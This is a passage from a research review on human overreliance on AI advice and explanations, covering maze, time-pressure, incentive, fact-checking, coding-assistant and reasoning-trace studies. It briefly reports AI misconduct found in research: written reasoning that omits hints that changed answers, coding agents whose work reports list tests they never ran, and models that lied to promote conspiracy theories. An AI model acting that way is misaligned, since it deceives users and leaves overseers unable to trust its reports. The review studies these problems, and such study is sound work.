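On a quiet day, she should compare the weights with the payslip. If the bank gave her only the long written reason, she would do better to accept the AI's answer, even though reading the reason is quicker than assessing the file alone. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking more worthwhile than accepting. When she has forty files, accepting is the better choice even with the weights. In CUE's terms, she has then dropped the explanation goal of verifying because of her task goal.

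### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by asking people recruited online which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people achieved in pilot tests. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would discover the mistake.

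| Study | Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; suggestion alone or with the path | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but not detectably in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, including 170 from study 1 | Path or written directions ("left, up, right") | More overreliance with written directions, in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286, including 255 from studies 1 and 2 | Five displays, one with a path that turned blue after crossing a wall | No overreliance with the blue path |
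| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze; path or no path | Less overreliance with higher pay, and with the path |
| 5 | 76 | Size of the maze; path or written directions | People gave up more pay for explanations that saved more effort |

In Study 1, people overrelied more in medium mazes than in easy ones when they had no explanation, as one would expect if people are more inclined to accept answers that are harder to check. In hard mazes, showing the path greatly reduced overreliance. The estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of overreliance were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it. For example, if people had accepted 60 percent of the wrong suggestions without the path, they would have accepted roughly 21 percent with it.

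Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected the path to help in medium mazes. They suggest these mazes weren't hard enough, which may be true, but they don't specify in advance how hard a task has to be. They had a similar problem with two earlier studies, which used questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both early because the effect did not appear to be large, and concluded afterwards that people could easily skim even the longer passages.

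In Study 2, written directions were no better than no explanation, although they contained the same path as the highlighting. The participants who saw the highlighted path came from the first study, so the two groups did not take part at the same time.

The 0 percent figure in Study 3 comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. The blue path also marked the AI's mistake, and software that could detect the mistake could have corrected the answer. The study shows that people reject an answer when they know it is wrong, but few real explanations can reveal this.

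In Study 4, each participant worked at a pay rate of 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of overreliance were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate.

In Study 5, participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The smaller payment rose or fell after each choice until they valued the two options about equally. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation showing the path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the path than for written directions. These amounts measure how much people value an explanation, but not whether they use it to check the AI.

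The maze path is an unusually good explanation because users can use it to prove the AI wrong. A user who compares weights with a payslip can spot a mistyped income, but can't tell whether the model gives income too much influence. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlights on photographs and text are similarly incomplete. So the time a check takes matters only if the check can find the error.

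### Working against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues used deadlines to vary the task goal. Participants used a set of rules to choose the best medicine for each patient, in puzzles adapted from the alien puzzles of Lage and colleagues. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation. Overreliance here meant giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

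Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before answering, and others saw them only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and no AI help, and a fourth worked without AI. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Overreliance among those who saw the recommendation first was 51 percent without timers and 56 percent with them, not a reliable difference (p = 0.13). One likely reason is that people kept the habits they formed under time pressure after the timers were gone.

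In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked either with timers or without them for the full 20 minutes. Each cell shows the figure without timers first, then the figure with them. The accuracy figures include half marks for an inferior medicine.

| When the AI helped | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| Before the user's answer | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
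| After the user's first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Time pressure reliably increased overreliance when users saw the AI's recommendation before answering (p = 0.008), but the increase was only marginal when they answered first. It is therefore unclear whether answering first protects people from the effect of time pressure, although overreliance under pressure was lower when they did so (p = 0.04).

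Under pressure, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups with AI help, but people who saw the recommendation first were about 14 seconds faster than those who saw it later. The faster group saved time by accepting the recommendation more often, with no detectable loss of accuracy, partly because the AI was usually right. A bank might still object if the few extra mistakes were expensive.

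The pressure was also mild in one respect, since nothing happened when the 60 seconds recommended for each puzzle ran out. Because every AI recommendation came with an explanation, the experiment can't show whether people under pressure read the explanation less or read it and accepted the answer anyway.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, gives some evidence that people rely more on AI under time pressure. The average weight that its 28 participants gave the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when time was short. That measure doesn't distinguish between good and bad advice, so the increase isn't necessarily overreliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) assumes that shorter deadlines increase reliance, and uses that assumption to test a measure of reliance. Its participants had one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools, and a valid measure should be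 higher for the shorter deadline.

### Paying people to be right

Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when a correct answer was worth more. More recent experiments agree only in part.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and set up the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some of them gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In one of these, with 843 participants, the payments reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised correct answers from 11 to 16 percent. But people without AI answered about 27 percent of questions correctly, so much of the harm remained. In another experiment,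 with 853 participants, the advice appeared automatically, and payment raised accuracy from 7 to 14 percent.

People may have kept following the advice more because they misjudged the AI's reliability than because they wanted to save effort. With equal gains and losses, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with access to the AI rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so answering was sensible given what they believed. Paying people more doesn't by itself correct a mistaken belief about how reliable the AI is.

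*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) reports a result that goes against the cost-benefit account. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented disease from X-rays of imaginary creatures, helped by an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and read that the disease was mild, while the other expected up to £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. With AI support, the higher-stakes group took longer and overrelied on the AI more, but was no more accurate.

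The groups were small, and they rated the importance of the diagnosis about equally, so raising the stakes may not have made it feel more important. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't validate their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. That would explain the difference from the mazes, where someone who tries harder can trace a path and find the wall it crosses. These participants had no explanation to check, and looking longer at an ambiguous picture may only have made them less sure.

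Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put part of the cost-benefit account into a formula. They leave out verification and consider only whether to accept the AI's answer or solve the task alone. In slightly different notation, a rational person accepts when

P(AI) ≥ P(own) − e/(r + l)

Here P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, and P(own) is the person's chance of being right alone. The term e is the effort of solving the task, r is the reward for a correct decision, and l is the loss from a wrong one. If e is 1 and r and l are both 5, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 80 percent of the time should then accept the answers of an AI that is right only 70 percent of the time. She could know all these figures and still defer to the less accurate AI, because the gain in accuracy isn't worth the effort of solving the task herself.

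Holstein and colleagues tried to offset that effort with a bonus for solving tasks alone. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, and showed them the AI's answer and its confidence. Without a bonus, participants accepted the AI's answer outright in 50.5 percent of cases. That share fell to 13.0 percent when every correct independent answer earned a bonus, and to 19.9 percent when the bonus applied only where the AI was unsure.

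But many people learned to collect the bonus without thinking for themselves. When the bonus applied to every photograph, they chose to "solve" the task and then gave the AI's answer 45.4 percent of the time, compared with 17.3 percent without a bonus. Some of this may have been honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they did it for the money. Both bonuses also made people accept less advice on photographs where the AI was better than they were.

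Accuracy was 64.3 percent without a bonus, 63.2 percent with the general bonus and 65.3 percent with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues call the improvement with the targeted bonus significant, but this is doubtful because their test statistic is 5.04, while an effect this small (d = 0.09) between groups of 60 would normally give about 0.5. The fall in acceptance is far too large for this problem to matter.

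Checking the AI's answer can bring benefits other than money. An officer who has to justify her decisions to a supervisor, or a trainee who wants to learn how the model rates applicants, would gain from checking even when the AI is right. A limited search found no recent experiment that varied accountability or a learning goal in this way.

### Interfaces that make people think first

A designer can also make it less convenient to accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision to make people reason about it. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing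 the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it.

The analysis covered 199 people. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people overrelied on it in 48 percent of cases with the forcing designs and 64 percent with ordinary explanations. They found the right ingredient in 27 percent of these cases with the forcing designs and 8 percent with ordinary explanations, while people without any AI found it in 49 percent. Overreliance on the whole decision, including the replacement, did not differ significantly (26 and 30 percent). Accuracy over all the questions did not differ significantly either, because people using the forcing designs also relied less on correct suggestions, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out.

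Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in willingness to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78) were not significant. However, participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

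The benefit also depended partly on how much people enjoy mental effort, a trait called Need for Cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high and low in this trait improved about equally at finding the ingredient, but only those high in it improved reliably on the whole decision, from 2 to 11 percent correct.

In the cost-benefit account, forcing designs work by making it less attractive to rely on the AI. An officer who has to wait 30 seconds anyway no longer saves that time by accepting the AI's answer. But she also has to wait when the AI is right. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. This reduced overreliance and improved their decisions. When trust was low, showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the recommendation did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

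Another option is to withhold the AI's answer and show only the evidence for it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually accurate. On 280 examples where the AI was unsure, they were right 69.3 percent of the time without help and 73.3 percent with search results and quotations that the AI had selected. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed this advantage, because it helped people when the AI was right but misled them when the AI was wrong. The evidence alone also helped when the AI was right, and it did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, showing the evidence alone no longer made a significant difference.

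### Calculation, anchoring or habit

An alternative to the cost-benefit account is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. People in a hurry stop adjusting sooner, so they end up closer to the AI's answer. Swaroop and colleagues favour this explanation of their results.

Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people generally dislike mental effort. They think people seldom analyse each explanation and instead form a broad impression of how competent the AI is, which guides their decisions. The short viewing times in the study of student dropouts fit this view. Vasconcelos and colleagues also treat effort as a deterrent, so people's dislike of it is consistent with their account. The two groups disagree about whether people reweigh that effort when the task or the stakes change, or accept the AI's answers out of habit.

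Much of the evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less. They may have anchored on their own answers, or they may have kept them because that was quickest. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, likewise cites earlier research in which people given more time were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's.

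The maze studies are harder to explain by a fixed habit, because the same people overrelied on the AI less when the pay went up. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, people offered the targeted bonus accepted 10 percent of the AI's answers where the bonus applied and 45 percent where it didn't. However, the bonus applied only where the AI had low confidence, so people may have been responding to the low confidence.

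To separate anchoring from calculation, researchers could show officers a recommendation and tell them truthfully that a computer had picked it at random. Accepting it would save time but be no better than guessing, so officers who cared about accuracy would have no reason to favour it. Anchoring would still pull their decisions towards it, since even arbitrary starting points can influence judgement. To test for habit, researchers could vary how serious a mistake would be from file to file while keeping the AI's accuracy and confidence the same. Officers who weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a mistake would check more often on files where a mistake would be more serious, while officers acting from habit would check all files at about the same rate.

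## Reading the written explanations of chatbots and coding assistants

A bank could replace its weights and rules with a chatbot that recommends refusing a loan and writes a paragraph to justify the refusal. The loan officer would not have to learn what red regions or the branches of a tree mean. In CUE's terms, reading the paragraph requires almost no visualization knowledge, so most of the difficulty moves to interpretation. She could understand every sentence and still not know what she can infer from the paragraph about the model.

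A chatbot generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, and nothing guarantees that the explanation reflects how it reached that answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) summarises research on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When hints changed these models' answers, the written reasoning mentioned the hints only a minority of the time.

Many readers assume that these explanations are faithful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included a roughly faithful account of how it reached the answer, some because a response cited sources and others because it went step by step. Three firmly rejected the idea.

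How much this mistake matters depends on the explanation goal. An officer who wants to verify a refusal can check a sentence about two late payments against the file, which is useful even if the late payments didn't influence the model. But an officer who wants to know whether the model is biased against retired applicants can't find out from the paragraph unless it is faithful.

Fluent text can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models told to argue for a theory substantially increased belief in it, and models told to argue against one were not consistently more effective. The models were allowed to lie, so the experiments show how persuasive such text can be, but not how often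 ordinary explanations mislead.

### A short explanation or ten passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a chatbot's explanation is as useful as the evidence behind it. Each of 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people. One group saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program. Another saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (then using GPT-3.5) wrote from the same passages.

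Participants judged claims correctly 59 percent of the time without help, 73 percent with the passages and 74 percent with the explanation. They took 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.01 minutes with the explanation.

The two groups made different mistakes, so the explanation is a less obvious choice than it looks for someone whose task goal is to save time. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims. The table shows participants' accuracy when the verdict was right and when it was wrong.

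| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably didn't notice much amiss. Those who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed a contradiction in it.

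Showing people arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT's usual explanation would have been right, partly because ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim. For example, the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked fifth in career wins, but ChatGPT made up a third-place ranking to support the claim that he was third.

Si and colleagues conclude that adding the explanation to the passages brings no benefit over the passages alone, but this is uncertain. The figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 77 percent with both and 73 percent with the passages alone, and 16 people in each group are too few to determine whether that difference is real.

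The difference in time mainly reflects the amount of text. It is weak evidence about users' goals, because everyone had the same job and no time limit. Ten passages of 188 words each come to almost 1,900 words, far too many to read properly in two and a half minutes. Participants must have skimmed, probably using the keywords the interface highlighted.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud sessions with an experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight hard questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Participants didn't know that Theta was right half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

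| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so when answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones.

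The best type of response depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, people were most accurate overall with sources alone, at 52.6 percent. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right nine times out of ten, they would be right about 74 percent of the time with an explanation and sources, and 69 percent with sources alone.

Explanations also reduced people's wish to know more. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question after an answer with no explanation, but only 28 percent did after an answer with one. The drop was similar when Theta was right, so a written explanation can satisfy people's curiosity whether the answer is right or wrong.

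Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly in 37 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

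Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at just under half. Participants still agreed with these three answers 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so something else about those questions could explain the difference.

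### Two ways of using a coding assistant

Programmers can often test what an AI gives them, so their work shows how people choose between reading the output and checking it in other ways. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, and distinguished two modes of use. In acceleration, programmers know what they want to write and use Copilot to write it faster. In exploration, they are unsure how to proceed and use Copilot to find options.

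Someone who doesn't know a software library may read a code suggestion as an example of how the library works, even though the suggestion is not strictly an explanation. Programmers who were using suggestions to write code faster only glanced at them to check for the expected function name or control structure, such as a loop. One dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Several complained that long suggestions broke their concentration.

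When exploring, programmers went through code line by line, compared up to ten alternatives and looked up documentation. They also wrote comments to tell Copilot what they wanted. In total, they spent 249 minutes using Copilot to explore and 105 minutes using it to accelerate their work.

The mode affected how programmers checked the code as well as how thoroughly they did so. Those who wanted to go faster spent a larger share of their checking time running the code than those who were exploring. Barke and colleagues suggest that the faster group wanted rapid feedback, while those exploring needed to understand the code, which was often too incomplete to run anyway.

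Programmers who were exploring also took shortcuts. One trusted a method because it appeared in several of Copilot's suggestions. The suggestions all came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Another accepted code that opened a file as read-only, couldn't work out why writing to it failed, and spent a long time on an unrelated fix.

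Acceleration resembles a task goal of saving time, and exploration often includes an explanation goal of learning how something works. However, Barke and colleagues inferred the modes from behaviour, including how people checked suggestions, rather than assigning them, so the modes differ in checking partly by definition. Programmers' knowledge also differed between the modes. In one two-part task, programmers accelerated through a familiar number sequence, then had to explore an unfamiliar plotting library. They may have changed how they worked because they knew less about the second part, not because their goals had changed.

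### Reviewing what a coding agent has done

A coding agent carries out a whole task, editing files and running commands, and then reports what it did. The developer can read this report instead of the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether such reports match the records of the agent's work. It also mentions an earlier study in which a programmer relied on a comment that described something the code didn't do. A false report could mislead a developer about much more than a false comment could, for example by listing a test that the agent never ran.

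Checking the code itself takes effort. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt distant from code they hadn't written, and one described their understanding of it as "very surface level". When they asked an agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have made changes elsewhere. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, each round of corrections makes it more tempting to accept the result without checking it. Some participants admitted to giving agents unrestricted autonomy and scrutinising them less.

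Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 202 developers, 105 of whom carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of these 105, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, which was not a reliable difference. Developers who gave agents more autonomy approved actions without close review more often.

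These associations come from developers' self-reports, and the goals behind them are uncertain. Perhaps developers read the code because they will have to maintain it, but see a request for approval as an interruption. A developer could also approve code that passes every test without understanding it. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) proposes that reviewers ask developers to explain a central mechanism or predict what happens in an unusual case, but whether this would help in everyday work is untested.

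### Do reasoning traces help people judge answers?

A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer, can be hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated traces from DeepSeek R1 as less interpretable and more demanding than summaries or explanations of them.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether traces help people who can't easily solve a problem themselves. They split 125 high school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave each person eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was right for half of the problems, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether it was right.

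| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the trace increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The two-sided arguments improved on the bare answer in both respects, and so did the summary, by smaller margins, although Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided arguments did.

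None of the differences for wrong answers is reliable. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a gap of 7 points is only about one standard error. The two-sided arguments may well help, since Si and colleagues also found less overreliance with them, but this study is only weak evidence that they do.

People accepted 87 percent of the answers whose trace they found helpful and 36 percent of the others. But their judgements were right less often when they found the trace helpful (56 percent) than when they did not (67 percent).

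### Effects of wording and layout

Some differences in how well people check an explanation come from the text rather than from their goals. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement about an image and a short scenario, along with the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning had a planted error, and everyone had to say whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

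People reported an error in 69 percent of texts that contradicted themselves and 66 percent of those with invented details, but in only 39 percent of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16 percent of the error-free texts. Omissions are hard to spot because readers have to notice something that isn't in the text. Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in reasoning from six models in which no errors had been planted.

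Park and colleagues also varied the tone at random. People reported errors in 50 percent of texts with cautious wording, 47 percent with neutral wording and 41 percent with confident wording, while their trust in the system hardly changed. These percentages appear to include texts without errors, so fewer false alarms could explain part of the drop. But the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording does make real gaps harder to notice.

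Layout can also affect how well people spot errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same solutions in six formats, with one error planted in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step text, participants located the error in 95.5 percent of faulty solutions and raised false alarms on 7.7 percent of sound ones. When the model first set out a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1 percent of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent of sound solutions. Slightly more people still preferred the planned format overall (26 percent, against 22 percent for plain text). Each person gave only one judgement per format in this part of the study, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

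### The reader's time and purpose

A limited search found no study that varied how long people had to read a reasoning trace. With ordinary text, people read faster and skip more words when they have less time. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), 39 people had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. With 30 seconds, they read 192 words a minute and skipped 39 percent of the words, compared with 166 words a minute and 31 percent with 90 seconds.

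*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked people's gaze and mouse movements as they read chatbot responses, and found that the early part got the most attention. With short responses, people reached the end quickly and went back over what they had read. Hurried readers of a long trace might therefore miss mistakes in its later steps, though the study didn't test this.

People with the same purpose can also read a trace differently. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) were all trying to diagnose errors in reasoning. Some examined the initial plan, some focused on key assumptions, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. Several found the traces too long, and some preferred to check individual steps with a web search.

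Purpose may also matter. When Lim and colleagues asked which format was best for various purposes, participants most often chose the plain text for understanding individual steps, the planned format for confidence in a decision, and one that split the problem into smaller questions for critical evaluation. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), one participant said that reading the reasoning might not be practical every time, but most said they would want to double-check it if they were asking for advice for themselves. People may not act on these preferences and intentions.

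How readers engage with an explanation can matter more than how much it contains. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations between people and a language model about social and political issues. Richer explanations were associated with knowledge gains only through users' cognitive engagement. But the researchers measured engagement and did not assign it, so people who learned more may have differed in other ways, such as interest in the subject.

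The search found one experiment that varied the kind of help people asked for. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit they wanted to improve and with a situation that had upset them. Before giving advice, the chatbot showed one group a statement about being supportive and another group a statement about relying on expert knowledge. Each statement appeared for five seconds, labelled "thinking". A third group saw no statement.

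The statement about expertise raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100, compared with no statement. The supportive one raised ratings of emotional responsiveness from 35 to 49. Neither effect depended reliably on the kind of problem, though some participants commented that the emotional support felt out of place when they only wanted help with a habit. The displayed "thinking" described the chatbot's intentions rather than the reasons for its advice. Cox and colleagues measured people's impressions and did not measure what they read or checked.

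## Measuring an explanation against the user's goal

Anyone who tests an explanation has to choose a measure of success, and each measure favours some goals over others. Forward simulation, which asks people to predict the AI's output, suits users who want to know what the AI will do, while scoring people's own decisions suits those who want to get their work right. Satisfaction ratings may matter most to a designer who wants people to keep using the system.

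Cost also influences the choice of test. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely cited scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that sorts tests into three levels: real users doing their real task, people doing a simplified task, and calculations without people, such as a faithfulness score. The cheaper tests are good substitutes only if they predict how people would do on the real task.

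### Predicting the AI or making a decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a stand-in task with a real decision, using the same 24 photographs of meals for both. In one experiment, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and predicted whether a simulated AI would put it above a certain percentage. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 worked without AI.

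Everyone who received explanations saw two types. One showed four photographs of meals the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Result | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with examples (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred examples | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy with examples when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
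| Accuracy with ingredients when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the examples when they had to predict the AI's decision, and the ingredients when they had to judge the meal themselves. The type of explanation made no difference to how accurately they predicted the AI, but people judging the meals caught more of its errors with the examples, even though they preferred the ingredients. A designer who followed the preferences from the stand-in prediction task would have happened to pick the better explanation for catching errors.

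Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI but can skip it when making a decision. They suspect that participants found the ingredient lists demanding and followed the recommendation to save effort. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much participants read. The explanations in the decision task also stated the AI's recommendation, which might have affected preferences. A repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

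Overall, participants judged 74 percent of the meals correctly with explanations and 68 percent with recommendations alone. This gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test appears to treat about 2,000 answers as independent when they came from 84 people.

Predicting what the AI will do is sometimes the user's actual goal rather than a stand-in for it. For example, a developer may want to know how a model will treat new cases, and testing her judgement about the meal would then be misleading.

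Buçinca and colleagues also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made participants study them more closely. Eleven people are too few to establish this, but the possibility matters for CoXAM because its reading strategies came from students thinking aloud. Users working silently may rely on shortcuts more often than those students did.

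### Which qualities people want for which use

Researchers who can't run the real task could at least measure the qualities of an explanation that matter most for that task. To identify these qualities, Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowdworkers with investing experience. The experts each considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis, and the crowdworkers considered an AI that advises on personal investments. Both groups used a five-point scale to rate how important 12 qualities were for several uses of an explanation. The table gives the combined averages for six qualities and three uses.

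| Quality of the explanation | Learning what the AI can do | Making a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Complete | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Open about its own limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Compact | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |

Participants put faithfulness and completeness well ahead of ease of understanding for an audit, but ranked ease of understanding among the top qualities for learning what the AI can do. One expert commented that leaving out some details might even help newcomers. Stability, meaning similar explanations for similar cases, mattered more for learning about a subject (4.27) than for making a decision (3.88).

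Participants also wanted to know how certain the AI was and when the explanation might not hold. Liao and colleagues point out that few explanation methods provide this information.

Crowdworkers and experts sometimes rated explanations differently. For learning what the AI can do, crowdworkers gave an explanation tailored to their needs 4.28 and a compact one 3.12, while experts gave them 3.63 and 4.00. Researchers who rely on their own sense of what users need may therefore optimise explanations for the wrong qualities.

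These ratings are 67 people's opinions about imagined situations, and Liao and colleagues caution against relying on the exact numbers. Another reason for caution is that people in the meal experiments preferred the explanation that helped them less. Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to weight a method's scores on the 12 qualities, then adding them into one score for each use. But a high score for ease of understanding can then offset a low score for faithfulness, and an unfaithful explanation would be no use to an auditor looking for bias.

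### A goal as a utility function

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025; revised 2026) proposes measuring how much an explanation improves a specified decision instead of scoring the explanation's qualities. Its framework has much in common with the theory of Harding and colleagues, but also provides ways to estimate the improvement from data.

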